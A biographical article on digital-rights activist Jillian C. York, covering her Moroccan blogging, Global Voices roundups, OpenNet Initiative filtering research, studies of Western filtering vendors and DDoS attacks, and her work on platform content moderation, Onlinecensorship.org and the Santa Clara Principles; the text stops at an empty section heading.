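# Jillian C. York: a professional biography

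## Education, Morocco and Global Voices

Jillian C. York is an American writer and activist who has worked on internet censorship since the mid-2000s. She is Director for International Freedom of Expression at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation. Her book *Silicon Values* (2021) is about technology companies' power over speech.

York's career spans two kinds of control over what people can say and read online: network filtering and content moderation. In network filtering, a government or an internet provider blocks a website for users in a country. The site stays online, so readers abroad can still see it, and readers at home can sometimes reach it through a proxy, a computer elsewhere that fetches the page for them. In content moderation, a platform decides under its own rules whether to remove, restrict or keep what its users post. A proxy cannot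 retrieve a post that the platform has deleted. York started with filtering, which she encountered while living in Morocco. By the time of her interview in Global Voices' *Meet Jillian C. York, a Globetrotting Free Expression Activist* (2014), she was also working on a project to collect data on what she called "non-state censorship" on social networks.

### Binghamton and Meknes

York earned a BA in sociology, with a minor in theatre, at Binghamton University in New York State. She concentrated on the Middle East and North Africa and wrote her thesis on the perception of Arabs in American media, as she explained in Global Voices' *Blogger of the Week* in 2008. She took a summer Arabic course at Al Akhawayn University, an English-language university in the Moroccan mountain town of Ifrane, then went back to the US and spent the next year looking for a way to return to Morocco.

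York wrote in 2012 that she spent a couple of months in Morocco in 2004 and moved there in 2005. In the 2008 interview she said she had returned to the US the previous August. Some biographies combine the two stays and place her in Morocco from 2004 to 2007. By York's dates, she lived there for two years, all of it in Meknes, a city of about 650,000 people with few foreigners, where she taught English at the American Language Center. Her essays from the period, which the magazine In The Fray keeps under *All posts by Jillian York*, are mostly about daily life, such as lunches with a student's family, street cats, and arguments about religion. In one of them she described her French as "almost nonexistent".

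She was also writing a book on contract, *Culture Smart! Morocco*, which came out in 2006 in a series of guides that explain a country's customs to visitors. Culture Smart!'s author page, *Jillian York*, still describes her as a teacher and writer living in Morocco.

York began the blog to keep friends and family up to date. She had already kept one for about four years on LiveJournal, an early American blogging service, but could not reach it when she first tried to log in from Morocco. In 2012 she called this her first personal encounter with online censorship. She experimented with proxies, gave up, and moved to a travel-blogging site whose owners later advertised her guidebook on their homepage. Then an online friend offered her hosting space, and she set up her own site, The Morocco Report. She may have misremembered the timing slightly, since in 2007 she reported that the LiveJournal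 block began in 2006, not 2005.

By then York was treating the blocks as a political matter. In a short 2007 piece, "No free Internet here", she told American readers that Morocco, unlike China, had banned only a few sites, most of them about Western Sahara, the disputed territory that Morocco largely controls. LiveJournal was also inaccessible, and Google Earth worked only now and then, allegedly because its close-up images showed the royal family's palaces. She complained that few people had mentioned any of this, recommended a Reporters Without Borders handbook on bypassing censorship, and ended by asking who would join her in taking a stand.

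### Summarising a country's blogs

Global Voices gave her an audience for the subject. The project grew out of a day-long workshop on global blogging at Harvard in December 2004. Its co-founder Rebecca MacKinnon recalled in Global Voices (2009) that the site started as a blog she and Ethan Zuckerman set up to organise the event. It became a network of volunteer authors, regional editors and translators. An author followed the blogs of one country and summarised what people there were discussing, with links and quotations, translating where necessary. Readers elsewhere could then follow conversations they would not have found or could not have read.

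York joined Global Voices because one of those summaries quoted her. Farah Kinani, who then covered Morocco, had cited The Morocco Report on the Nichane affair of December 2006, in which the authorities arrested two journalists from a magazine that had analysed popular jokes. York noticed the link some months later, saw that Kinani had stopped writing, and offered her help to Amira Al Hussaini, the Middle East and North Africa editor, who asked for weekly roundups.

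In December 2009, York wrote that she had joined Global Voices in April 2007. She had given the date as April 2006 in the 2008 interview, but that must be a slip. A few answers later she said that she had started "over a year ago", the post that led her to Global Voices was about events in December 2006, and the archive page *Latest posts by Jillian C. York from April, 2007* includes her first roundup.

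That first roundup, published on 15 April 2007 as *Morocco: Bloggers talk about the soul of Morocco and recent bombings*, is typical of the form. A *New York Times* article had called Fez the soul of Morocco. York quoted replies from a foreigner living in the old city who called it a ghetto for most of its inhabitants, a rival blog that defended it, and another that looked for authenticity away from the tourist areas. She then did the same for the suicide bombings in Casablanca. One of the blogs she quoted on Fez, The Morocco Report, was her own, which she did not mention. A few days later she summarised Moroccan reactions to the Virginia Tech shootings in the United States, and she later wrote that this was when she realised how much citizen media mattered.

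### The YouTube block

On Friday 25 May 2007, Moroccan bloggers reported that they could not open YouTube. In Global Voices' *Morocco blocks access to YouTube* (2007), Sami Ben Gharbia relayed speculation that videos critical of the king or sympathetic to the Western Sahara cause had provoked the block. *Latest posts by Jillian C. York from May, 2007* lists four posts York wrote about the block that month, from the first notice to the return of the service.

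The longest, *Morocco: YouTube is Blocked, and the Blogoma is Not Happy* (2007), uses the local word for the Moroccan blogosphere in its title. York translated much of the angry reaction from French. One blogger found that a music video embedded in his page no longer played. He told his readers not to look for technical explanations, because Maroc Telecom, the country's main provider and a subsidiary of the French company Vivendi, had censored YouTube. Another called for a boycott of the provider. A third planned a petition to Vivendi and blamed Moroccan users, himself included, for staying silent when LiveJournal and Google Earth were blocked.

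York quoted her own appeal to other bloggers to speak out, this time identifying it as hers: "I know that keeping quiet won't help." She also printed two of the replies to it from people who saw some sense in a block, saying that leaving them out would be unbalanced. One suggested that terrorist organisations could be using the site to communicate in plain view. The other did not think censorship would solve anything but could see why a government would resort to it.

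Some readers then denied that there had been a block, writing that they were in Morocco and watching YouTube as they typed. Timing and the block's limited reach partly explain this. York pointed out to one of them that her article was by then nearly a year old. A Moroccan blogger had also corrected Ben Gharbia's post at the time of the block, writing that only Maroc Telecom had cut off access and that customers of the two other networks, Wana and Meditel, could still open the site. According to Reuters' *MOROCCO* (2007), the outage lasted four days and Maroc Telecom called it a technical glitch. The bloggers could establish that many people had lost the site at the same moment, but they could only guess who had ordered it and why.

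The episode was both a professional and a political turning point for York. In 2008 she called it her most memorable experience in blogging because she had been able to report the news before the large outlets did. She returned to the subject repeatedly. In January 2008 she published a "Censorship Update" about sites that had once been open and now worked only sporadically, according to the summary in *Latest posts by Jillian C. York from January, 2008*.

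### Fouad Mourtada

The next Moroccan case concerned a Facebook profile rather than a blocked website. On 5 February 2008 the authorities arrested Fouad Mourtada, a 26-year-old IT engineer, for creating a profile in the name of Prince Moulay Rachid, the king's brother. On 22 February a court in Casablanca sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 10,000 dirhams (then about $1,000, according to York). Two Amnesty International delegates observed the trial, and the organization judged in *Morocco/Western Sahara* (2008) that it fell short of international standards of fairness.

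Two days after the verdict, York, by now in Boston, collected bloggers' reactions in *Morocco: No Justice for Fouad Mourtada* (2008). She opened by noting that a Facebook search for "George W. Bush" returned more than 500 results and that nobody was prosecuting their creators. Most of the bloggers she quoted were outraged, among them a Moroccan-Dutch monarchist who wrote that her pride in the country had suffered for the first time. But York also quoted a commenter who doubted that the case was best seen as one of free speech. He noted that American law protects a person's name and likeness against "misappropriation of persona", even when the impostor makes no money from them. Another commenter thought the fine was justified but the prison term was absurd.

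That objection has some force, since the profile used a real man's name. But it concerns whether Mourtada had wronged the prince, and a civil claim would have dealt with that. York wrote on her blog, in *Fouad Mourtada is Free!*, that what he did was "silly, stupid even, but not a crime".

The king pardoned him on 18 March. York counted 25 days served, starting from the sentence, while The Register's *Morocco's Facebook faker is freed* (2008) counted 43, starting from the arrest. An online petition for his release had drawn almost 9,000 signatures. In *Morocco: Bloggers React to Fouad Mourtada's Release From Prison* (2008), York quoted the group DigiActive, which called the pardon a huge victory for digital activism. She followed this with the view of the Committee to Protect Bloggers that the release was good news for Mourtada but not for free speech, because it had taken a royal pardon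 to free him. The committee's reading is safer, because the pardon left the reasoning behind the conviction intact for use against others, and no one can tell how much the petition influenced the palace. On her blog, York asked whether he would be able to work as an engineer again and named three other bloggers who were still in prison. Asked a few weeks later about the future of Moroccan blogging, she said that people were afraid to use blogs for politics, "and rightly so".

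### Beyond Morocco

Moving home had weakened York's connection to the Moroccan blogosphere, the subject she knew best. In her 2014 essay *My Third Country as a GVer*, she wrote that she felt this connection fade over the years and began to cover Palestine, Egypt or Syria when colleagues could not. *Latest posts by Jillian C. York from October, 2007* shows that she was already reporting on Syrian bloggers who objected to the arrest of forum users and the blocking of Blogspot, Google's blogging service. In February 2009 she wrote about new blocking in the Gulf, where Bahrain and Qatar were adopting policies similar to Saudi Arabia's. She also wrote for Global Voices Advocacy, the project's arm for censorship and imprisoned bloggers, and helped with the Arabloggers meetings, which brought together writers from the region.

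York did not claim to be neutral. During the war in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09, when Israel was keeping foreign reporters out, she passed on accounts from a friend in Ramallah whose family in Gaza was sending him text messages. A year later she called the war a massacre and said the coverage by Global Voices had been among the best available because it conveyed the human side that other outlets missed. Reporting through personal contacts provided testimony that foreign reporters could not collect, but it depended on the authors' friendships.

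York counted exactly 500 posts by April 2012, all unpaid apart from a few plane tickets. The work also led, through an introduction from Zuckerman in 2008, to her job managing the OpenNet Initiative, a university-based project that tested and documented internet filtering by governments.

### Talk Morocco

In July 2009 York had an idea for her own site, a forum where Morocco's separate blogging circles would answer the same question. She was fed up with how little they talked to one another, and roundups only reported conversations already under way. In *Talk Morocco Wins the BOBs!*, York recalled taking the idea to Hisham Khribchi, a blogger and Global Voices colleague she had not yet met in person. He supplied the name and the design, and they presented Talk Morocco five months later at an Arabloggers workshop in Beirut.

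Each month the two editors set a topic and published essays on it. Early topics included the status of women, what it means to be Moroccan, and the country's next ten years. Anyone could contribute, and the essays carried Creative Commons licences, which let others republish them. The wider purpose resembled that of York's undergraduate thesis. In a 2010 post she complained that Western media still presented Morocco as a land of camels and snake charmers, and that many people could hardly imagine a Moroccan blogosphere, let alone one of more than 50,000 blogs, most of them in French. She hoped to add Arabic translations so that the site would address Arabic readers as well as Western ones.

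On 15 April 2010 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle named Talk Morocco Best English Weblog in its Best of Blogs awards (Deutsche Welle, *The BOBs*, 2010). According to York (2011), in *The BOBs 2011*, the site won both the jury's prize and the users' vote in that category after receiving very little recognition before. Al Hussaini, the editor who had taken York on in 2007, sat on the international jury with another Global Voices member, as Global Voices disclosed in *Best of Blog Awards 2010 and the Winners Are* (2010).

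### The board

In 2011 the volunteers of Global Voices elected York to its board of directors. Two of the board's nine seats were for the founders, three for community representatives and four for outsiders whom the board chose. It met four times a year, mostly by conference call. York said her main job was to make sure that the staff and the other directors heard the authors' concerns, because one author who felt unheard could affect the whole community.

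She won a second three-year term in March 2014, alongside Aparna Ray for the volunteers and Mohamed ElGohary for the staff. She was writing less for the site by then, and her subjects had moved further from Morocco. The later entries in *Latest posts by Jillian C. York* deal with American student debt, the theft of mobile-phone encryption keys by US and British spies, and ways to help Syrian refugees. Global Voices (2017) announced elections for all three community seats that spring, and York's term ended at the end of March 2017, two weeks short of ten years after her first roundup.

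## Research at Harvard's Berkman Center, 2008 to 2011

The Berkman Center for Internet & Society, now the Berkman Klein Center, is a research centre at Harvard University that studies how the internet affects law, politics and public life. York was working there by August 2008, when she described her office on a colleague's blog as "constantly abuzz with discussion: of Internet filtering, surveillance, and sheep". Her main employer at the centre was the OpenNet Initiative (ONI), which worked on filtering and surveillance. The sheep was the mascot of Herdict, a smaller project in the same room.

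ONI was a partnership between the Berkman Center, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and the SecDev Group in Ottawa. According to ONI's *About ONI*, its founders set out to investigate filtering and surveillance "in a credible and non-partisan fashion". The universities of Cambridge and Oxford also took part for a time. The Berkman Center's *OpenNet Initiative* page names the Open Society Institute and the Ford and MacArthur foundations as funders. The partners stopped working under the ONI name in December 2014 but promised to keep the archive online, according to ONI's *Looking Forward* (2014).

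York joined the OpenNet Initiative (ONI) as a team member and was its project coordinator by September 2010, when it published *New Report from ONI*. She also wrote for ONI's blog and wrote or co-wrote two of its reports.

### How ONI tested for filtering

The Moroccan bloggers who lost access to YouTube in 2007 could not tell a deliberate block from a technical fault. The OpenNet Initiative (ONI) had a procedure for telling them apart, which it explained in its *ONI Methodology, Tools, and Data FAQ*. Researchers started with two lists of web addresses. The global list was the same for every country and contained mostly popular or provocative sites in English. Regional experts compiled a local list for each country, with sites in its own languages and any that people there had reported as blocked. The lists covered politics, social topics such as sexuality and gambling, armed conflict, and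 internet tools such as email and translation services.

A researcher or volunteer inside the country then ran a program that requested every address on both lists. At the same time, a computer in a country that did not filter such material, such as Canada, requested the same addresses. If a page opened in Canada but failed in the country being tested, ONI looked at the errors and page text the program had recorded. Some censors return a page announcing the block, while others make it look like an ordinary network error. Where necessary, ONI repeated the test over days or weeks and through several internet providers.

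The results applied only to the listed sites on the dates of the tests. ONI withheld its software and full raw results to protect testers and avoid helping censors, which made its work harder for outsiders to check. It eventually tested in 74 countries. In August 2009 it reported that 14 of the 18 countries it had surveyed in the Middle East and North Africa were filtering internet content.

The Berkman Center introduced Herdict in February 2009 in its *Herdict Web* announcement. The site let anyone report whether they could open a website, and it pooled the reports by country and provider. York wrote some of the site's text. She explained in We Media's *The Verdict of the Herd* that 1,000 reports of YouTube failing in Tunisia would point to filtering, while a few from the United States would more likely mean a local fault.

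### West Censoring East

ONI's tests could establish that an internet provider was blocking a site. York's last major study at Berkman, *West Censoring East* (Noman and York, 2011), was about the companies that supplied the means to do so. She wrote it with Helmi Noman, a researcher at the University of Toronto. It named nine countries whose providers had used American or Canadian filtering products: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Tunisia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The Berkman Center's announcement, *The Use of Western Technologies by Middle East Censors, 2010-2011* (2011), repeated the report's headline figure of over 20 million people affected. That figure is the World Bank's estimate of all internet users in the nine countries, including any who never tried to open a blocked page.

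These products block websites by category. The vendor sorts sites into categories in a database. McAfee's SmartFilter database held more than 25 million sites in over 90 categories, and that of its American competitor Websense was slightly larger. An internet provider installs the software and selects the categories to block, such as pornography, dating or proxies. When a customer requests a page, the software looks up the address and returns a block page if the site belongs to a selected category. The vendor keeps sending new entries, so a site can be blocked in a country without any official having looked at it. The provider can also add its own addresses. Noman and York found that these were often local opposition sites, and that the vendors' lists covered Arabic material less thoroughly than English.

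A vendor's mistake can therefore affect a whole country. In 2008 SmartFilter listed Twitter, the internet radio site Last.fm and LiveJournal as dating sites, so they were blocked in places that blocked dating sites, such as the United Arab Emirates. York had been unable to reach LiveJournal from Morocco, but she and Noman did not determine whether Morocco used any of these products. In January 2011 Amira Al Hussaini, York's editor at Global Voices, found that Bahrain had blocked her personal blog. SmartFilter had listed it as pornography, and Kuwait and the Emirates were blocking it too.

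The most closely documented case was in Yemen, where ONI reported in 2009 that YemenNet, a state company and the country's main internet provider, was using Websense to block sex education and privacy tools as well as pornography. Websense had a published policy against government censorship, except to block child pornography or keep minors away from pornography. When ONI asked about Yemen, the company replied that it believed it had identified the subscriptions involved and had stopped their database downloads. York published the reply on ONI's blog that August.

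A year later ONI found that YemenNet was blocking ONI's own website. The block page gave the category as "Proxy Anonymizer", and Websense's database listed the site under "Proxy Avoidance", although it offered no tools for getting around censorship. About ten days after ONI confirmed the block, Websense moved the site to "Educational Institution", and it became accessible in Yemen shortly afterwards. If Websense had cut off every Yemeni download in 2009, its 2010 correction should not have reached YemenNet.

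A second clue came from York's personal site, which YemenNet blocked as pornography shortly after she published a 2010 post called "Filtering Sex in the Arab World", which contained the terms "sex" and "LGBT". Websense listed her address under "Sex" only when it began with "www". Without the "www", the address had no Websense entry and the site opened normally in Yemen.

Noman and York wrote that they could "infer, but not definitively establish" that updates were still arriving. They could see the change in the database and the change in Yemen, but not any communication between Websense and YemenNet. Someone at YemenNet could have lifted the block by hand. The labels on YemenNet's block pages also differed slightly from Websense's category names, and by January 2011 ONI had found through testing that the provider was using Netsweeper, a Canadian competitor, so it may already have been changing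 products. Even if the updates came from Websense, the company had not necessarily lied, because it might have missed a YemenNet subscription.

In a foreword to the report, ONI's principal investigators argued that a filter is more than a neutral tool put to an unexpected use, because its maker keeps deciding what belongs in each category after the sale. They were anticipating a defence that filtering companies could offer, that parents, schools and employers buy the same software for legitimate reasons. Netsweeper advertised that telephone companies could use its product to meet government rules "based on social, religious or political ideals". Noman and York asked the vendors to adopt policies protecting free expression, or at least to state their position publicly. Websense's experience in Yemen suggests that such a policy achieves little if the company cannot tell who is using its product.

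### Attacks on independent media

In December 2010 York and four colleagues published *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks Against Independent Media and Human Rights Sites* (Zuckerman, Roberts and colleagues, 2010). In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many computers send a website so many requests that it cannot respond to its real visitors. Unlike filtering, this makes the site unavailable to users everywhere. The researchers chose nine countries where they thought attacks were likely: Burma, China, Egypt, Iran, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tunisia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. They searched news reports, surveyed site administrators, interviewed twelve of them, and held a one-day meeting of publishers and network experts.

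The news search also covered break-ins, defacements and attacks outside the nine countries. It found 140 attacks on more than 280 sites between September 2009 and August 2010. The team invited 317 sites to take the survey, and 45 responded. Of those, 62 per cent had suffered a DDoS attack in the past year and 72 per cent had experienced national filtering. Among the DDoS victims, 55 per cent said their internet provider had shut their site down in response, and only 36 per cent said the provider had successfully defended it.

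The 62 per cent figure is a poor guide to how common attacks were, because some of the local experts who suggested sites knew the team's work, and administrators who had been through an attack had more reason to answer. Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledged both problems and used the survey mainly for information on types of attack and defence. They were also cautious about blame. Most of the administrators they interviewed suspected their national government, but none had clear evidence. York was blunter when she spoke to New Scientist. Giles, in *Politically charged web sites face frequent attacks*, quoted her as saying, "There is almost always a political component to these attacks." Politically motivated attacks need not come from governments, and the team had found many activists who claimed responsibility for attacks.

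An attack in December 2009 brought York's colleagues into contact with her next employer, EFF. Attackers calling themselves the Iranian Cyber Army redirected the addresses of Twitter and Mowjcamp, an Iranian opposition site, to their own page. Twitter was back within a couple of hours, but Mowjcamp, a small customer of its domain registrar, stayed down for six weeks, until EFF helped arbitrate between the companies involved. Zuckerman and colleagues therefore advised small sites to consider large hosts such as Google's Blogger, which could absorb most attacks at no charge. They acknowledged that a large host might also censor its customers, a danger York had described three months earlier.

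### The quasi-public sphere

York had been receiving messages from activists whose Facebook accounts had disappeared. In May 2010 she discussed the problem on a panel at the Global Voices Summit with Victoria Grand of YouTube and the Hong Kong activist Oiwan Lam. In September ONI published her paper on it, *Policing Content in the Quasi-Public Sphere* (York, 2010). She used "quasi-public sphere" to describe privately owned platforms that serve as places of public debate. She compared them to shopping malls, which draw people away from public streets but may forbid them to hand out leaflets. American courts have sometimes protected speech on private property, as in a 1994 New Jersey case about anti-war leaflets in malls, but York thought a similar legal remedy against Facebook was highly unlikely.

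She compared content moderation on five platforms as it stood in 2010:

| Platform | Rules | Removal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Real names compulsory; terms of service in five languages, on a site available in over 100 | Users reported one another with a click; the company did not explain what happened next | A system for copyright claims; otherwise a form, with no clear procedure |
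| YouTube | Legal terms plus plain guidelines with examples | Staff reviewed videos that users had flagged | A query form |
| Flickr | Legal terms plus guidelines, including a ban on "being creepy" | Usually a warning first | No formal process; users could write to staff |
| Twitter | Short rules with no explicit mention of hate speech | Rare, mostly for copyright or spam | No procedure described; some users recovered accounts by writing in |
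| Blogger | A content policy listing six possible penalties | Ranged from a warning page to deletion | Available for blogs wrongly removed as spam or for copyright |

Clear rules did not prevent bad decisions. In 2007 YouTube closed the account of Wael Abbas, an Egyptian campaigner against torture, after he posted a video of two police officers sodomising a bus driver with a stick. The video helped convict the officers in Egypt. YouTube first defended its decision, then restored the account and the videos. York's examples suggested that moderators were judging violent images without knowing why someone had posted them.

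On Facebook it was harder to find out what had gone wrong. The company removed the profile of Kacem El Ghazzali, a Moroccan atheist blogger, and a Facebook group of young people who wanted to separate religion from the state in the Arab world. It reinstated the group within days, but not his profile. Najat Kessler, an activist in the United States, believed she had lost her account for criticising Islam. Facebook asked her for identification, and a month after sending her driving licence she had heard nothing. Meanwhile, members of an Arabic-language Facebook group called "Together to close all atheist pages on Facebook" were reporting atheists' profiles to the company.

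York hypothesized that Facebook's software automatically disabled a profile once enough users had reported it, and that a staff member might review it later. She had some support for this, because in the summer of 2010 Facebook blamed automated systems for removing a "Boycott BP" group and a post by the American politician Sarah Palin, which users had allegedly reported in large numbers. Facebook thereby confirmed that it used automated moderation, but not that the number of reports triggered it. York also could not establish that the campaign against atheists had worked. The company's message to Kessler concerned her identity, so its real-name rule could also explain her case.

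York described her Facebook examples as "anecdotes indicative of a broader problem". They were anecdotal because they came from people who had complained, and York had no figures for how many accounts Facebook removed or how often it was wrong. The examples show that Facebook made serious mistakes and that the people affected struggled to get an explanation, but not that it treated activists worse than other users. They also do not show that Twitter and Blogger made fewer mistakes, although York found no widely reported permanent removals of activists from either service.

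York's argument that Facebook is hard to leave depends less on the anecdotes. Someone who loses a YouTube account can upload the same video to Vimeo, and a blogger can change hosts, but a Facebook user cannot take a network of friends to another site. That May, more than 11,000 of Facebook's over 400 million users had pledged to quit over its privacy settings. In a post written before the paper came out, York said she was staying because the activists who had lost accounts wanted them back, and she could not help with their campaigns from outside. Sami Ben Gharbia, a Tunisian activist and her colleague at Global Voices, went further in a comment. He wrote that privacy was chiefly an American and European concern, and that people living under censorship could not do without what was often their main source of information. York mostly agreed, although she did not think that only Westerners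 cared about privacy.

She ended the paper without proposing a standard for acceptable speech, since she thought no single answer would suit every country. She asked companies to consider the human rights effects of their policies, make their procedures open, and set up ways to resolve disputes with activists and ordinary users. She wrote that users should press companies for better policies or consider leaving. The Global Voices panel had made more concrete suggestions, including human reviewers with knowledge of local languages and politics, staff responsible for human rights, and an independent body to mediate between activists and companies.

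### Notice

The uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt renewed interest in the paper. In January 2011 Markus Beckedahl, an organiser of the Berlin digital society conference re:publica, invited York to speak about it. York wrote afterwards that she had been unable to see her notes and had to improvise. She concentrated on cases that had become more important since she collected her first examples. In November 2010, two months before the Egyptian revolution began, Facebook had taken down "We Are All Khaled Said", a page commemorating a young Egyptian killed by the police. Flickr had removed Hossam el-Hamalawy's photographs of Egyptian security forces. She did not object to YouTube's practice of putting a warning in front of graphic videos, which left them available.

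York also answered people who wondered why she criticised Facebook more than Flickr or YouTube. She argued that many viewers reached videos and photographs through links from other sites, so the owners could move their work "without much suffering". A Facebook user's audience was already on the site and might not follow the user elsewhere.

York's biographies often mention her place on Foreign Policy's 2011 list of 100 Twitter accounts. Verso, the publisher of *Silicon Values*, writes that the magazine named her "one of the top 100 intellectuals on social media". The magazine itself described the list more lightly, as a "who's who of the foreign-policy Twitterverse", quoted in Joyner (2011), *FP Twitterati 100*. It promised readers 100 accounts that would inform, infuriate and delight them, in an introduction reprinted in Mwenda (2011), *Foreign Policy names Andrew Mwenda as one of the top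 100*. The list included Boris Johnson, the president of Rwanda and Al Hussaini, whom the magazine introduced as "cat-loving". York called the 2012 list useful but predictable, and complained that by readers' counts only nine to fifteen of the 100 were women.

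## EFF and the Berlin years, 2011 to 2020

York joined EFF in 2011. The organisation, founded in 1990, combines lawsuits, policy analysis, campaigning and software development. She became its Director for International Freedom of Expression, a job that covers platform censorship, state censorship and digital security, according to the programme of NetHui (2019), a New Zealand internet conference.

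York and EFF opposed the Philippines' Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 because it limited criticism online, and preferred a rival bill that Filipino internet users had drafted together. In May 2014, she and the American privacy activist Jacob Appelbaum gave a talk on digital security. They suggested that privacy advocates could learn how to reach ordinary people from the safer-sex and harm-reduction movements.

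York also became a regular columnist for Al Jazeera English, and in 2011 she wrote for several American outlets about social media and the Arab uprisings. In *The Revolutionary Force of Facebook and Twitter*, an article for the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, she described how blogs and Facebook gave Moroccans information and a place for discussion that the country's mainstream media did not. That June, she wrote about the dangers of social media in a Bloomberg column, *When Social Networks Become Tools of Oppression*.

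EFF was slower than York to treat platforms as censors. EFF (2016) recalled that when it first looked at the issue, Facebook was much smaller and it was easier to suggest that unhappy users go elsewhere. By 2016 EFF thought that leaving "isn't so easy", as York had argued in her 2010 paper on the quasi-public sphere. It still held that companies had a right to restrict what they hosted, but also that they had a moral obligation to consider the harm to innocent users.

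### Onlinecensorship.org

York co-founded Onlinecensorship.org with Ramzi Jaber to systematically collect the kind of cases that her 2010 paper had presented as anecdotes. She dated the idea to her first trip to Palestine, in late 2011. She and Jaber were reacting after a post disappeared from the Facebook page of the British band Coldplay. The post supported a project called "Freedom for Palestine" and had drawn nearly 7,000 comments, most of them favourable. According to EFF, Facebook had removed it after several users reported it as abusive.

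Jaber's organisation, Visualizing Impact, which applies data journalism and design to social issues, ran the project with EFF. Global Voices (2014) reported that the Knight Foundation gave the project $250,000 through its News Challenge in June 2014. York moved to Berlin that September, as she told Global Voices readers, and kept her job at EFF. She also lists a fellowship at the Centre for Internet and Human Rights, part of the European University Viadrina, in *About Jillian C. York*.

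The site opened in November 2015. People who had lost a post or an account on Facebook, Flickr, Google+, Instagram, Twitter or YouTube could fill in a questionnaire about what had happened and how it had affected them, and attach screenshots. The site also explained each platform's appeals process. York said in CNN's *Facebook censorship under the microscope* (2016) that for more transparency, "we'd need to collect the data ourselves".

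York and three co-authors wrote the first report, *Unfriending Censorship* (Anderson, Stender and colleagues, 2016). It analysed 161 usable submissions out of 186 received in just under four months. Of these, 119 concerned Facebook. People most often reported losing a whole account, and the most common reasons they were given were nudity and a false name. *Unfriending Censorship* states that these two reasons explained the majority of the Facebook cases, but its own counts are 20 for nudity and 16 for names, together 30 per cent of the 119.

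*OnlineCensorship.org launches first report* (2016), a summary by the project team that EDRi republished, reports that 53 per cent of affected users had not appealed, and that half of those did not know how to. Platforms restored content in only four cases and did not reply to about 50 people. One woman whose name was unfamiliar to English speakers sent Facebook three forms of identification and still lost her account, along with her photographs and messages.

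A member of the team also learned by accident what a temporary ban involved, after posting a picture from a breast cancer awareness campaign that showed one bare breast. Facebook logged the user out, required an admission that the picture broke the rules, and imposed a 24-hour ban. During the ban, the user could not post, send messages, comment on outside sites that used Facebook's system, or manage Facebook pages needed for work, but could still buy advertisements.

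The survey could not show how often platforms made mistakes. That would have required knowing how many decisions each company made and how many were wrong, and the team did not obtain data from the companies. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that the survey data were not representative. Respondents chose to take part, and those who had lost an account may have been the most motivated. The site was only in English, so Americans dominated the responses. Some removals were correct under the rules. One man had posted a labelled anatomical picture of a naked man and woman and did not appeal, because he accepted that Facebook prohibited it.

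Of the respondents, 61.6 per cent believed they had lost content because other users had reported it. This was consistent with York's suspicion in 2010 that groups could silence people by reporting them together, but the result also needs caution because the respondents, like York at the time, were mostly guessing.

To widen its sample, the team launched an Arabic version in October 2016, earlier than planned, after a series of bans on Palestinian content. York told Global Voices (2016) that more languages would let the project compare countries and regions. A second report, *Censorship in Context*, covered April to November 2016. Slashdot's *EFF Report Finds 74% Of Censorship News Stories Are About Facebook* put the number of cases at 294 and described them as media reports, whereas EFF described them as reports from users. Either way, Facebook's 74 per cent share is weak evidence of whether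 it moderated worse than its competitors, since it also had far more users than most of them.

### What users could not find out

The survey was better suited to studying what platforms had failed to explain, which York did with three academic researchers. Their paper, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, Myers West and colleagues, 2019), analyzes 380 submissions from November 2015 to August 2017. The self-selected sample is less of a problem for this question, because a notice that does not identify the offending post is faulty whoever receives it. The sample still cannot show how common such notices were.

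In 108 of the submissions, people were unsure which post or action had led to the penalty. Only 190 were confident that they understood the decision. Facebook told an Australian whose page had many contributors only that one post contained "malicious or misleading content". The owner guessed it was either a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about a Chinese plan for a global power grid, and offered to delete it. Facebook refused to restore the page and still did not identify the post.

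Without explanations, users formed their own theories. Ninety-six suspected political motives. They included vegans, opponents of vaccination, and supporters of Donald Trump and of Bernie Sanders. Fifty thought that software had made the decision. Suzor and colleagues could not verify these suspicions and did not treat them as proof of bias. They argued that the lack of explanation encouraged conspiracy theories and that vague rules could conceal real bias.

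Their first recommendation was that a platform should tell users which post it removed, which rule the post broke, how the platform found it, and who or what made the decision. They accepted one exception, which was that the platform could withhold the name of the person who complained, because disclosing it could expose that person to harassment.

Suzor and colleagues were more sceptical of the totals that companies had begun to publish. The number of posts removed does not show whether the removals were right, and a company can publish such figures to deflect demands for real accountability. They wanted independent researchers to be able to use data on individual decisions to test for bias and compare platforms.

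### The Santa Clara Principles

York had been working on standards for platforms since at least 2011, when she helped write a guide to account deactivation and content removal for the Berkman Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. A larger coalition of civil-society groups, lawyers and academics presented the Santa Clara Principles on 7 May 2018 at a content moderation conference in Washington, according to the launch text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

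The Principles made three demands, called Numbers, Notice and Appeal. Companies should publish how many posts they removed and how many accounts they suspended for breaking their rules. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, they should also tell all users what they prohibited and each affected user why they had acted. Finally, they should provide a robust way to appeal. The coalition described these as minimum standards and did not try to settle what platforms should allow.

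Suzor and colleagues counted themselves among the academics and groups behind the declaration, and wrote that it drew partly on early findings from their analysis of the Onlinecensorship.org survey. They did not describe York's contribution separately.

Companies complied only in part. YouTube published its first detailed figures on rule enforcement in April 2018, and days later Facebook released a lightly redacted version of its moderators' guidelines. Civil-society groups had been asking for such disclosures for years, but these came before the launch in May and so cannot be credited to the Principles. A year after the launch, New America's *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (2019) found that all three companies reported on their removals but left out many of the details the Principles recommended. That September, York and Harmon (2019), in *Innocent Users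 Have the Most to Lose*, complained that platforms boasted of how much extremist content they filtered but would not explain how they defined it or what protected innocent users.

The coalition issued a revised version in 2021 after an international consultation. The headings of the consultation report on the Santa Clara Principles website show that participants thought the first version had neglected automation, government influence, moderators' knowledge of local cultures, and penalties other than removal and suspension. The revised text allows companies to use automated moderation only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process, as York and her colleague Corynne McSherry quoted it in EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026). Unlike an appeal, this condition applies before a removal, but it sets no numerical threshold, so each company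 can decide how much confidence is enough.

### Caught in the Net

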